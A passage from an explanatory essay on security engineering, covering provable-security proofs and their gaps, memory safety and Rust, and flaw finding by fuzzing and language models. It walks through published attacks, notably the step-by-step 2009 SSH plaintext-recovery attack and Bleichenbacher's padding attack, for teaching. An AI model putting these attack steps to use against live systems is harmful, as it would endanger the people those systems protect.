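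Suppose first that *F_K* were a truly random function. As long as *r* never repeats, a fresh random mask hides each message, and the ciphertexts contain no information about *b*. If *r* repeats, the attacker can combine the two ciphertexts so that the masks cancel, which reveals where the messages differ. The attacker's advantage is therefore at most the chance of a repeat. With *q* messages there are *q(q − 1)/2* pairs, and each pair has the same *r* with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. For 2⁴⁰ messages, about a trillion, the chance of any repeat is at most about 2⁷⁹ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁹.

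The reduction handles the difference between this ideal and the real cipher. Its wrapper acts as referee, encrypting with a function that might be either the real cipher or a random one. If the attacker guesses *b* correctly, the wrapper bets on the real cipher. An attacker who did much better against the real cipher would thus give a way to tell it from a random function. One correction remains, because a block cipher never sends two inputs to the same output, while a random function occasionally does. The full bound is

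advantage ≤ 2ε + 3 × 2⁻⁴⁹,

where ε measures how well any algorithm with a similar budget can tell the cipher from a random shuffling of all possible blocks. The second term is a little above 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 190 trillion. With the 64-bit blocks of older ciphers, repeats become likely after a few billion messages, so users would have to change keys long before reaching 2⁴⁰.

Proofs of this kind can also show how much a cleverer attacker could improve on known attacks. For CBC-MAC, a common way of detecting tampering, Bellare reports that the known attacks start to work at roughly the number of messages where the proof's guarantee ends.

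### An attacker who controls the network

A protocol involves several messages, which an attacker may be able to misuse without breaking any cipher. To study this problem, researchers often use a simpler attacker, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in the early 1980s. Every message passes through the Dolev-Yao attacker, who can read, block, replay or alter it. The attacker can also invent messages and take part as an ordinary user, but can open an encrypted message only with its key. Fett's network attacker, from the first section, has much the same powers.

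A few rules define what this attacker can learn. For example, anyone who has an encrypted message and its key can read the message, and anyone who has two messages can join them. Software can then search for a sequence of steps that leads to a forbidden outcome. Suppose a nurse's tablet sends an encrypted command to unlock a medicine cabinet. The attacker can't read the command, but can record it and send it again at night. A search would find this attack even though no rule mentions theft, and the designer could fix it by making the cabinet reject commands it has already received.

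The rules don't cover everything that real ciphers and numbers do. Koblitz and Menezes describe a proof with a similar simplification. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell proved the security of a method that two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. The proof treated the values they exchange as abstract objects, but real devices exchange points with two coordinates, and the final check covered only one coordinate of each point. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann changed the unchecked coordinates in transit. In a quarter of attempts, both devices agreed on a key of zero, which the attacker also knew.

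### Choosing which queries to allow

In the chosen-plaintext game, attackers can ask for encryptions but not for decryptions. The game therefore doesn't cover the attack Daniel Bleichenbacher used in 1998 to break PKCS#1, a standard for RSA encryption that web browsers used. Damgård stresses that the attack didn't break RSA itself. A correctly formatted message had to begin with certain bytes, and servers' error messages revealed whether a decrypted message did. RSA also lets anyone turn the encryption of a number *m* into the encryption of *m* times any number they choose, without knowing *m*. An attacker could therefore capture one ciphertext, send the server many altered versions, and use each response to narrow down *m*.

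Theorists already had a definition that covered this attack. In the *chosen-ciphertext game*, the attacker can also have the referee decrypt anything except the ciphertexts it is trying to read. Hardly any real server would do this for strangers, but a full decryption, or a notice that the ciphertext was invalid, also reveals whether the format was right. A scheme secure in this game is therefore secure against attackers who learn only about the format, even if its designers never considered format errors.

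Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had designed OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA, to meet this stronger definition. Bellare reports that Bleichenbacher's attack doesn't work on OAEP, although he and Rogaway hadn't thought of such attacks, and that RSA Corporation then adopted OAEP in its standard. An earlier scheme by Dolev, Dwork and Naor met the definition under weaker assumptions, but it was many orders of magnitude less efficient than any practical scheme.

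The journal version of *Critical perspectives on provable security* puts OAEP's proof first in a list of major security proofs that turned out to contain fallacies, though other cryptographers later found a valid proof for its use with RSA. In 2001, Manger showed how to attack OAEP using the time a server took to reject a ciphertext, or the kind of error it returned. The game leaves out both signals, because its referee replies only that a ciphertext is invalid.

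Designers also have to decide what counts as a win for the attacker. Under the standard definition of a secure digital signature, from 1984, an attacker wins by forging someone's signature on a new message. Koblitz and Menezes note that nobody then worried about people claiming someone else's signature as their own, because there was no motive to do so with handwritten signatures. But in an online lottery where players sign their chosen numbers, Bob could wait for the draw, create a new key under which Alice's signature on the winning number passes as his, and collect her prize. Some schemes that meet the 1984 definition allow this. In 2015, researchers found a similar flaw in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that identify websites, in time to fix it before release.

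In this case, the definition contained a hidden assumption about motives. A stricter definition could rule out making a key that fits an existing signature, without mentioning lotteries, but someone first had to notice that the old definition allowed it.

### How an attack got around a proof about SSH

SSH, the remote-login protocol, sends data in packets, each containing a four-byte length, the data and some padding. The sender encrypts the packet and adds a *MAC*, a short tag computed with a secret key, so that the receiver can detect tampering. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) showed that the existing design was insecure, proposed several small changes, and proved that the changed versions resisted chosen-ciphertext attacks. In a draft internet standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) promised that applications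 adopting its changes would "provably resist" such attacks.

In their model, packets have no length field, and the receiver takes in a complete packet and returns either the message or a single error. Real SSH software can't work this way because it must decrypt the first block and read the length to find where the packet ends, and only then can it check the tag.

In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, turned this gap into an attack. SSH usually encrypted in CBC mode, which combines each message block *pᵢ* with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it, so that *cᵢ = F_K(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ pᵢ)*. The attack works as follows:

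1. The attacker records a ciphertext block *cᵢ* and the block before it, *cᵢ₋₁*.
2. The attacker sends *cᵢ* to the server as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it, combines the result with *c′*, the last ciphertext block of the previous packet, and reads the first 32 bits as the new packet's length.
3. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time. When the server has received as much data as the length calls for, it checks the tag, finds it wrong and reports an error.
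4. The amount of data sent reveals the length. Combining it with the first 32 bits of *c′* and *cᵢ₋₁*, both of which crossed the network in the open, gives the first 32 bits of *pᵢ*.

In this basic form the attack always works, after about 2²⁷ blocks on average. OpenSSH, which with its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH installations, was harder to attack because it rejected lengths above 2¹⁸ bytes and lengths that didn't fit the block size. A random length passes the first check about once in 2¹⁴ tries and both checks about once in 2¹⁸. Any failure ended the connection, but OpenSSH reacted differently depending on which check failed, so an attacker could still recover 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴. Albrecht and colleagues did this several times against ordinary OpenSSH. They recovered 32 bits only from a server they had modified to make success more likely. Low odds matter less when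 a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password each time.

The attack also worked against one of the versions proved secure, which began each packet with a new random block. If someone added that version to OpenSSH in the obvious way, an attacker could recover 32 bits of a repeated secret in at most 16,400 connections. Three other proven versions resisted it. One of them used counter mode, which is related to the randomized scheme above and which Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre had by then written into an SSH standard. Albrecht and colleagues warned that resisting their attack didn't prove a version secure against errors of this kind.

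*Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) supplied that proof for counter mode. In its model, the attacker can deliver ciphertext in pieces, which the receiver buffers until a packet is complete. The model also includes the features of SSH and OpenSSH that matter for security. All these additions describe how the software handles data. The 2009 team had found the gap by tracing step by step how OpenSSH processes a packet, which required close reading of the code but no theory of who might want to attack it.

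### The dispute over provable security

TLS, which protects web traffic, went through a similar cycle more than once. According to Koblitz and Menezes, Hugo Krawczyk proved in 2001 that its way of combining encryption with a MAC was secure, but the proof left out padding. An attack in 2003 exploited padding errors. A revised TLS appeared in 2006, and in 2011 other researchers proved it secure, assuming that an attacker couldn't tell errors apart. In 2013, an attack used timing to distinguish them.

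Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011) say in *Provable Security in the Real World* that provable security has an important role in designing systems, but warn that attacks outside the formal analysis can break protocols. In a line quoted in the slides *Reconciling Provable Security and Practical Cryptography*, they add that omitting a single fine detail can greatly change how an analysis applies in practice.

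Koblitz and Menezes go further and call "provable security" an oxymoron. They think the word "proof" gives outsiders false confidence, and prefer to call these results arguments. They write that cryptography deals with "malicious human opponents who are clever, devious, and powerful", whose abilities formal models have often understated. They also warn that features added to make a proof work can complicate a protocol and open it to attacks outside the model.

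Their earlier articles drew angry replies. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called their claims "utterly wrong". The blog post *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* argued that relying on intuition can hardly protect against more attacks than defining a class of attacks and proving security against it. Damgård's reply is more useful because it includes a test case. A reduction to RSA, even an inefficient one, would have excluded Bleichenbacher's attack on the old PKCS#1 before anyone thought of it. Likewise, a feature that seems to serve only the proof may be blocking an attack that nobody has found yet.

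The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out whole categories of attack and let testers concentrate on the rest, while Damgård accepts that every proof holds only in a chosen model. Past attacks support both points, since a good definition can exclude an attack like Bleichenbacher's and still miss one like the SSH attack. The remaining problem is noticing what a definition omits. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) argues that work in cryptography reflects the sensibilities of its community. If so, people with the same training may overlook the same things. *Mind the Gap* (Cohn-Gordon and Cremers, 2017) surveys the differences between proofs about messaging apps and the apps themselves, and asks researchers to state more openly what their analyses leave out.

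### Passwords bring psychology into the formula

Machines generate the keys in these games at random, but people usually choose their own passwords. A good password protocol leaves an attacker nothing better to do than try passwords on the server one at a time. Let *p₁* be the share of users who have the most common password, *p₂* the share who have the next most common, and so on. If the server allows *q* guesses per account, then for a randomly chosen user

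chance of success ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_q + ε,

where ε now covers the chance of breaking the cryptography. Proofs often assume that users choose evenly from a dictionary of *N* passwords, which turns the sum into *q/N*. With a million passwords and ten guesses, that comes to one in 100,000.

People don't choose passwords evenly. In 2009 a hacker stole about 32 million passwords from the website RockYou, and nearly 1% of them were "123456". If the hospital's 5,000 employees chose the same way, an attacker who tried "123456" once on each account would get into about 45 accounts. If they chose evenly from a million passwords, the expected number would be 0.005.

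The attacker in this formula is still the worst case, trying the most common passwords first. The psychology concerns the users, and someone has to measure which passwords they choose. The hospital could avoid that measurement by issuing random passwords, which would make *q/N* correct. A blocklist of common passwords would lower the first few terms. Neither helps if an employee gives the password to a caller, because the formula covers only guessing.

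Security proofs for password protocols can also leave out ordinary capabilities. Koblitz and Menezes describe a protocol that Halevi and Krawczyk proved secure against attackers who contact the server only while posing as the victim, Alice. Boyarsky then showed that, with some encryption schemes that met the proof's conditions, an attacker who watched Alice log in could learn her password by posing as a second user, Bob.

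### When the hard problem turns out to be easier

A reduction can also lose its value when its attacker model is right. It shows that any successful attacker could solve a problem believed to be hard. Bellare notes that if someone finds an easy way to solve that problem, the scheme may still be secure, but the proof is no longer a reason to trust it.

This has happened repeatedly with new and little-studied problems. In one case that Koblitz and Menezes describe, designers claimed at least 80 bits of security for two versions of an encryption scheme, meaning an attack should take about 2⁸⁰ steps. Other researchers recovered the private keys in 5 minutes and 30 minutes.

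In November 2026, Anthropic published AI-discovered results about a much better studied family of problems, which concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems are the basis of the US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both meant to withstand quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, the main result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. With the number of components fixed, its running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component. Cryptographers had expected the running time of any attack to grow far faster.

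The algorithm changed a belief about how quickly the problem gets harder as it grows, but it doesn't threaten the standards as they stand. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions, so older attacks still need far less computation. The standards also gain strength by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, so the faster growth doesn't directly apply to them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the work doesn't break lattice cryptography, and Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports Anthropic's view that it poses no real-world risk to today's security.

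On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. This suggests a failed hardness assumption rather than a query missing from the attacker model. The companies also said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect the new US standards, and are unrelated to the lattice results.

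The two failures need different repairs. After the 2009 attack, SSH's users could keep the same block cipher and change how they used it. Weak mathematics has to be replaced, and nobody knows which mathematical problem will fail next. CIRG therefore recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which engineers can quickly swap one scheme for another, neither of which requires knowledge of attackers.

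Searching for such weaknesses is mathematics too, so a STEM AI could do it, although its results would be just as useful to an attacker. Deciding what to do with the results takes judgment about other people. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and are withholding their methods, and they note that American labs aren't the only ones doing this research. How quickly everyone else needs to switch to the new standards depends partly on how soon another group finds the same weaknesses and what it does with them. Both companies now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously intended.

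## How much does removing whole classes of software flaw achieve?

Engineers can also rule out one type of mistake in every program written in a given language, without proving anything about what each program is meant to do. They have worked longest on *memory errors*, which are breaches of memory safety such as buffer overflows and the Heartbleed bug.

### How memory errors happen and how Rust prevents them

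Suppose the hospital's programmers wrote its login service in C. The service reserves 16 bytes, at addresses 1000 to 1015, for the name a user types. The byte at address 1016 records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 for no and anything else for yes. C doesn't check that data fits in the space reserved for it. If the programmers forgot to limit the name's length, someone who types 17 letters puts the last one at address 1016 and becomes an administrator.

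A program can also use memory after releasing it, a flaw called use-after-free. When a nurse logs out, the service releases the memory that held her session and may reuse it for a doctor's session. If part of the program still has the old address, the nurse's next click may run with the doctor's permissions.

Most languages prevent both errors. Microsoft (2019) explains that they usually rely on a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and works out which memory is free to reuse. Operating system kernels and similar software can't afford that overhead, so programmers wrote them in C and C++. Rust is about as fast as C but has no garbage collector. Instead, its compiler enforces a few rules, which McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2025), in *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, summarize:

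- A value has at most one owner.
- Other code can *borrow* the value through a reference, but no reference can outlive the owner.
- A value can have either one reference that allows changes or any number of read-only ones.

The nurse's leftover address breaks the rule about outliving the owner, so the compiler won't build the program. Overflows are harder to catch in advance, because the length of a name isn't known until someone types it. Rust therefore keeps each buffer's length with it and checks every write as the program runs. A 17th letter stops the program, so the attacker doesn't become an administrator, but may still be able to crash the service and lock doctors out.

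Some code can't follow these rules, for example when it controls hardware or calls a library written in C. Programmers mark such code `unsafe`, which permits five extra operations that the compiler doesn't check, such as following a raw memory address. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the other checks still apply there. Programmers usually wrap unsafe code in a function that safe code can call. By Rust's standards, the wrapper is faulty if any safe caller could make it corrupt memory. This worst-case assumption is much like the cryptographer's, except that it covers all calling programs instead of all attacking algorithms.

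### Mitigations and safer hardware

For decades, defenders mostly tried to make memory errors harder to exploit. Address randomization loads parts of a program at unpredictable places, so an attacker who wants to jump to a particular piece of code has to guess where it is. With 16 random bits, each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. But this defense depends on a guess about the attacker's technique, though not their motive, because it assumes that they need an address and don't have one. A flaw that leaks memory may reveal the address, and an attacker who enters the 17-letter name doesn't need it, because the administrator byte comes right after the name wherever the program puts them.

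Such measures have helped, but Microsoft still traced about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed and catalogued to memory errors, despite mitigations, code review, training and automated analysis. Google has since added bounds checks to standard C++ data structures. Google says this reduces risk but won't make C++ fully memory-safe, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?*

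CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, moves the checks into hardware. A CHERI pointer contains an address, the range of memory it may reach, and what the program may do there. A hidden tag shows that the pointer is genuine, and overwriting the pointer with ordinary data clears the tag. In the login service, the pointer to the name would cover addresses 1000 to 1015, so the processor would block a write to 1016 whatever the attacker intended. Much existing C code needs only small changes to run on CHERI, but it also needs new chips, and catching every use-after-free takes extra software.

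### What happened on Android

The best field evidence comes from Android. Around 2019, Google began to favor memory-safe languages for new code while leaving most old code in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) reports that the number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 to a projected 36. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time.

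The decline is surprising because most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google attributes it to people finding and fixing flaws in old code, which leaves most of the remaining flaws in new code. If a flaw lasts λ years on average, the density of flaws after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/λ) times the original density. With Google's 2.5-year average, five-year-old code has *e*⁻², or about 14%, of the flaws it started with. A team that stops adding unsafe code can therefore make its software much safer without rewriting the existing code.

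It is hard to say how much of the decline Rust caused, because Google was improving its older C and C++ code at the same time and there was no version of Android developed without Rust for comparison. Google suggests that the improvements to older code may be why the decline was steeper than its simulation predicted.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 per million, is some 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate.

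Other differences between the two bodies of code could distort the comparison:

- Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. With a 2.5-year average lifetime, they would have found about 55% of the flaws in two-year-old code. Correcting for this would roughly double the Rust figure, if people search Rust code as hard as C.
- The teams may have chosen Rust for different kinds of components. Vander Stoep did match changes by size and use overlapping groups of developers, but for measures such as how often teams had to withdraw a change (about four times less often with Rust, for medium and large changes). The vulnerability figures have no such matching.
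- The two communities count flaws differently, as Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns. Rust developers may report a library because safe code could misuse it, even if no program does. Almost any C library can corrupt memory if someone calls it wrongly, and people usually blame the caller.

The last of these makes Rust look worse in public databases. None of them seems large enough to explain a nearly thousandfold gap, although the data come from a company that has invested heavily in Rust.

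The one Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Google fixed it before any public release. Even if it had shipped, an older mitigation in Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have made it unexploitable. Scudo places inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory, so an overflow causes a crash instead of silent damage.

Memory errors still turn up elsewhere in Android. In December 2026 Google fixed 85 flaws, two of which could let attackers run code remotely with no action by the user, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026). RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) describes these two as an out-of-bounds write in a video decoder and memory corruption in the system that carriers use for voice calls. Google knew of no attacks using any of the 85 flaws.

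### Translating old C code into Rust

Old code gets safer with age, but some of it faces the internet and can't wait. In 2024 DARPA, which had also run HACMS, announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a program to automate translation and produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer's. The work usually goes roughly like this:

1. A tool or language model translates the program. Older tools work almost line by line and keep C's raw addresses, so most of the result is unsafe Rust. Language models write more natural code, often one module at a time.
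2. The tool or model then removes unsafe code. It has to recover facts that C doesn't record, such as how long a buffer is and which part of the program should release it. In the login service, the bare address 1000 becomes a reference that includes the length 16.
3. Finally, the developers test whether the two programs behave alike. They can run the old program's tests on the new one, or use *differential fuzzing*, which gives both programs the same generated inputs and compares the results.

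*SpeC2Rust* (2026) scores translated projects on how much low-level unsafe behavior remains, whether they compile and pass the original end-to-end tests, and what the translation costs.

A translation that behaved exactly like the original program would keep its flaws. When someone types a 17-letter name, the old login service makes them an administrator, and the new one must not. Somebody has to decide which differences are repairs and which are mistakes. The tests can also have gaps. In *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026), an AI agent also translates the tests and is told to leave out any that call a function with no Rust equivalent. If the translation lost a feature, the test for that feature could be left out too.

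By 2026, language models could translate widely used software. Google's security team used AI and differential fuzzing to translate giflib, an image library, from C to Rust. The new version ran as fast as the old, but the translation still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). In November someone published a Rust version of curl, a very common data-transfer tool, and put the cost at $8,600. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, replies in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026) that writing code once was never the hard part, and that the agents had unusual help because AI models had trained on curl's code for years and thousands of test cases were available. An old hospital system with few tests and little documentation would be harder to translate.

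### Checking the code beneath Rust's guarantees

Every safe Rust program depends on unsafe code that someone else wrote, much of it in Rust's standard library. The library has about 34,000 functions. About 7,500 are unsafe, and another 3,000 are safe to call but use unsafe code internally. In November 2024 the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services began a public contest that offered cash rewards for verifying them.

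Cook and colleagues report that contributors using the main tool, Kani, wrote 725 *proof harnesses* by hand in sixteen months. A harness is like a test, but it calls a function with a symbolic value that stands for all possible inputs, and Kani then explores every path the function could take. People couldn't write enough harnesses by hand, so the team built Autoharness, which generated 16,748. Of these, 11,970 passed. Most of the others failed because of timeouts, unsupported features or missing models of code outside Rust.

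About 85% of the passes are for functions that are safe to call, and show that no input leads to the errors Kani checks for, even inside any unsafe code those functions use. But 622 are for unsafe functions with no written conditions on their use, and a person still has to work out whether those functions are harmless or Kani missed something. Kani doesn't check for data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination, or for violations of Rust's rules about overlapping pointers. Autoharness also skips the library's 9,635 generic functions, which work on many types of data.

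The project found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, only lesser problems such as incorrect safety comments and missing `unsafe` labels. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that Rust's existing tests work well. But in November 2026, Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported several memory-safety bugs that it had found in the same library with an AI-powered scanner. Bae (2026) writes in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that programs written entirely in safe code could trigger some of them.

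Bae traces the bugs to programmers' mistaken assumptions. In some unsafe code, they assumed that other code would never *panic*, Rust's term for stopping on an error. A panic halfway through moving data can leave two copies that both seem to own the same memory. Elsewhere, they assumed that users' own implementations or the underlying system would behave correctly. Bugs that depend on users' implementations tend to occur in generic functions, which Autoharness skips, so the null result may reflect the tools' limited coverage as much as the library's safety.

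The compiler can have flaws too. In October 2026, someone reported an 11-year-old bug in the Rust compiler that lets safe code read freed memory. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) reports the Rust project's view that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. In December, Anthropic reported another bug, more than seven years old, which Claude had demonstrated with a five-line program (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*). An attacker who only sends data to a finished program can't choose its source code, so such bugs matter most where defenders rely on the compiler to contain untrusted code.

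Rust's rules also make full proofs of correctness easier. Microsoft is writing new cryptographic code in safe Rust and proving that it matches published standards. Rust's ownership rules remove much of the need to reason about which pointers refer to the same memory, according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*.

### Where knowledge of attackers comes in

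Memory safety is a property of machines, so the Rust compiler can reject the nurse's leftover address without modeling nurses or thieves. Translating C into Rust requires knowledge of the two languages and of what the program does, so a STEM AI could do both the checking and the translation.

*Secure by Design* (Rebert and Kern, 2024) dates the first report of a memory error to 1972, and the industry was still struggling with such flaws half a century later. But much of the case for putting this much effort into them, and for changing languages to remove them, came from records of attacks. Google's Project Zero team tracks flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed, and the overwhelming majority of these are memory errors, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety*.

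An engineer without such records could have reached part of the same conclusion. Knowing how computers work is enough to see that a program that lets outsiders write to the wrong address can lose any other protection it has, including its password check. Memory errors also cause crashes, which are worth preventing anyway. But without considering attackers, the engineer might have thought a fault that needs a 17-letter name was too rare to justify replacing a programming language. Attack records showed that people would look for such faults and use them.

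Choosing which code to convert first requires less knowledge of attackers. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, follows a "Rule of 2", under which code may have at most two of three properties: it handles untrusted input, it uses an unsafe language, or it runs with high privileges. Its engineers have replaced the parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, because they process whatever a website sends. Anyone with a diagram of where data enters the program, which is a capability model, can apply the rule. Attack records would improve the order, for example by showing that criminals favor one kind of image file, but a team that knew only which code was exposed would still make sensible choices about where to start.

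### The flaws that remain

If the hospital rewrote its login service in Rust, the database would still run the string as a command, because the program would store the string correctly in memory and pass it on unchanged. As another example, Kobzol notes that programmers in any language can forget to restrict an admin dashboard to administrators.

Such flaws rank high on the yearly list of software weaknesses that MITRE, a nonprofit, orders by frequency and severity. In 2025, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in someone else's browser, was first and database injection was second. Missing authorization was fourth, out-of-bounds writes were fifth, and use-after-free was seventh.

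Engineers can exclude some of these flaws the same way they exclude memory errors. A database library can accept only commands that the programmer wrote and send the user's text separately, as data that the database never runs. Google reports that building such rules into its development tools has worked very well against cross-site scripting. Authorization flaws are harder to exclude because the correct rule depends on the hospital. A programming language can't determine whether a nurse on one ward should see another ward's records. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes the wider category of *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, usually without causing a failure that automated tools detect.

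Attackers who can no longer use memory errors might turn to other kinds of flaw, but the evidence is thin. Android's figures imply about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and about 114 in 2024, but growth in the code could explain the increase. In Google's simulation, which uses numbers similar to Android's, the code doubles every six years. At that rate, 70 vulnerabilities would have become about 125 by 2024. The figures also cover only reported flaws, which may not be the ones attackers used.

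Individual attacks show that a determined attacker has other routes. In August 2026 someone published a version of arrayref, a widely used Rust package, that pulled in a second package whose installation script downloaded malware. The Rust security team thought the attacker had probably compromised the author's computer or credentials, according to the Russian-language report *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* (2026). The attack needed no memory error, because Rust runs such scripts as ordinary programs with the rights of the developer who installs the package.

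## Can software flaws be found without thinking like an attacker?

New programs written in safer languages can still have logic bugs, and much old C code will stay in use for years, so defenders also have to look for flaws one at a time. Much of this search is mechanical, and tools can do it without information about who would send a harmful input.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

The earliest fuzzers fed programs random data. Modern ones are usually *coverage-guided*, meaning that they track which parts of the program each input reaches:

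1. Start with a pool of sample inputs, such as a few valid image files.
2. Pick one and change it at random, for example by flipping bits or splicing in part of another file.
3. Run the program on the result and record which branches of the code it takes.
4. If the run reached code that no earlier input reached, add the new input to the pool.
5. If the program crashed or failed some other automatic check, save the input for the developers.
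6. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 makes the search far faster than blind guessing. Suppose a program compares the first four bytes of a file with a fixed label, one at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. A random file matches about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs only thousands, because it saves the first file whose first byte is correct, which reaches a new comparison, and then varies that file to find the next byte. The attacker who guessed the hospital's reset code letter by letter used the same shortcut, but relied on timing instead of coverage to tell when a letter was correct.

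Kani, described in the previous section, used *symbolic execution* to cover all possible inputs with one symbolic value. At each branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition that leads to each. A solver then checks whether any value meets all the conditions on a path and also causes a failure. Suppose the login service reads a number *n*, rejects it if it is below 0 or above 16, and writes to position *n* of a 16-byte buffer, whose positions run from 0 to 15. If the service accepts *n*, then *n* is at most 16, and a bad write requires *n* to be more than 15. The solver therefore returns 16, which the service should have rejected.

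Symbolic execution tools are limited by the number of possible paths through a program. Forty independent two-way branches give 2⁴⁰ paths, or about a trillion. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay on an Imperial College London website, adds that these tools have difficulty with pointer arithmetic, outside libraries and complicated file formats. Fuzzers handle all three better because they run the program.

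Neither method uses any information about what an attacker wants. Both rely on a *bug oracle*, an automatic test for whether a run went wrong. The simplest oracle is a crash, but many memory errors don't cause one. The 17-letter name in the previous section, for example, made its sender an administrator without crashing the program. Developers test with tools such as AddressSanitizer, which surrounds each buffer with forbidden memory and stops the program if it touches that memory. The same oracle works for nearly every C program, because no program should write outside its own buffers, whoever is using it.

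### What fuzzing found, and what it cost

Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source software. *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported that, five months after launch, the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, according to Google, it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

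Each further bug takes more computing to find than the last. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Falk ran fuzzers for over four CPU-years on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within the same time could require doubling the number again. In a simple model that explains this, one bug turns up once in a million inputs, the next once in two million, the next once in four million, and so on. After *N* inputs, a fuzzer has probably found the bugs that turn up more often than once in *N* inputs, so doubling *N* adds about one bug, however many it has already found.

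That rule holds for a given fuzzer, but a new method can change the chance of finding a flaw. Google began using language models to write fuzz targets, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to a library. The Hacker News (2024) reported that this let fuzzers reach 370,000 more lines of code across 272 projects and exposed a flaw in the cryptographic library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written targets could not have found it. It also warned that running a line of code once doesn't show the line is free of bugs, since it may fail only with certain values.

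In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. According to DARPA, the seven finalists together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta won with ATLANTIS, which combined language models with fuzzing and symbolic execution. Teams could show that a flaw was real by submitting an input that triggered it, so this contest, too, relied on oracles that don't require modeling an attacker.

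### Language models that read the code

In 2026, language models began finding serious flaws mainly by reading code. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported on February 5 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who ran the search at Anthropic, gave the model each project's code and ordinary programming tools, with no instructions on how to use them. They focused on memory errors because a crash or AddressSanitizer can confirm them. People checked the findings before the team reported them.

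The model's methods varied. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, fuzzing and a first reading of the code both failed. The model then read the history of past changes, found a security fix, and looked for other places with the same mistake. In OpenSC, a smart-card tool, it searched for functions that C programmers often misuse. In CGIF, an image library, it found that the programmers had assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original, and worked out when the compression method makes it larger. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could have run every line and branch of CGIF and still missed this flaw.

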